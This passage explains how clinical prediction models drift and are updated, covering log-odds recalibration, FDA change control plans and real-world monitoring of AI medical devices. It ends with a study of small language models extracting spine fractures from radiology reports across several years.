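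One remedy is to predict what would happen under a stated treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends this for intensive care. A model might give a patient a 30% risk of death without ventilation and 15% with it. These predictions don't become wrong just because the doctor chooses ventilation. Researchers would ideally build such a model with data from randomised trials, but they can also use ordinary records if they adjust for why doctors chose each treatment.

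### Updating a model

If a model ranks patients well but overstates their risk, the repair can be simple. Recalibration shifts every prediction by the same amount on the scale of log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} + \delta.$$

Lowering a stated risk of 10% to 5% requires a $\delta$ of about −0.75. The same shift lowers 30% to 17%. It doesn't change how patients rank by predicted risk, so the AUC stays the same. Fixing poor discrimination requires a larger change, such as adding new inputs or refitting the whole model. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) warns that refitting a model on recent patients alone can overfit it to a small sample.

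Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when it starts to drift quickly, rather than on a fixed schedule of every year or two. A 2026 review, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, concludes that simplicity and local recalibration help a model work at a new hospital more than a complex design does. It also cites an intensive-care model whose AUC stayed above 0.80 both at a later date and in a different place.

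Under US rules, changing a medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discourages frequent updates. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes how manufacturers can avoid some of these applications. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one, though some other changes still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). For example, the maker of a sepsis model might agree in advance to recalibrate it every year and to release the new version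 only if it passes a set test.

Such a plan deals with changes to the model, but EuroSCORE went wrong even though the model had not changed. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to detect and correct changes in the performance of AI-enabled medical devices already in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that, according to the request, current evaluation methods were not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* stresses that the agency was gathering views, not setting out proposed or final rules. The FDA's announcement named generative AI among the technologies that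 raise these concerns.

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of test on language models. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune small models on radiology reports from 2017, then had them find neck fractures in reports from 2018 to 2022. Over those years the patients' ages, the share with fractures, and the length and wording of the reports all changed. The study measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the fractures and raises few false alarms. Over successive 90-day windows, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 averaged 0.87 with ordinary LoRA, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The 1-billion-parameter version averaged 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A modified training method raised the averages to 0.89 and 0.75 and reduced the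 variation in both. These figures don't show whether accuracy declined over time. Gemma 3 also dates from 2025, so its original training may have included medical writing from the test years, which no model deployed in 2018 could have learned from.
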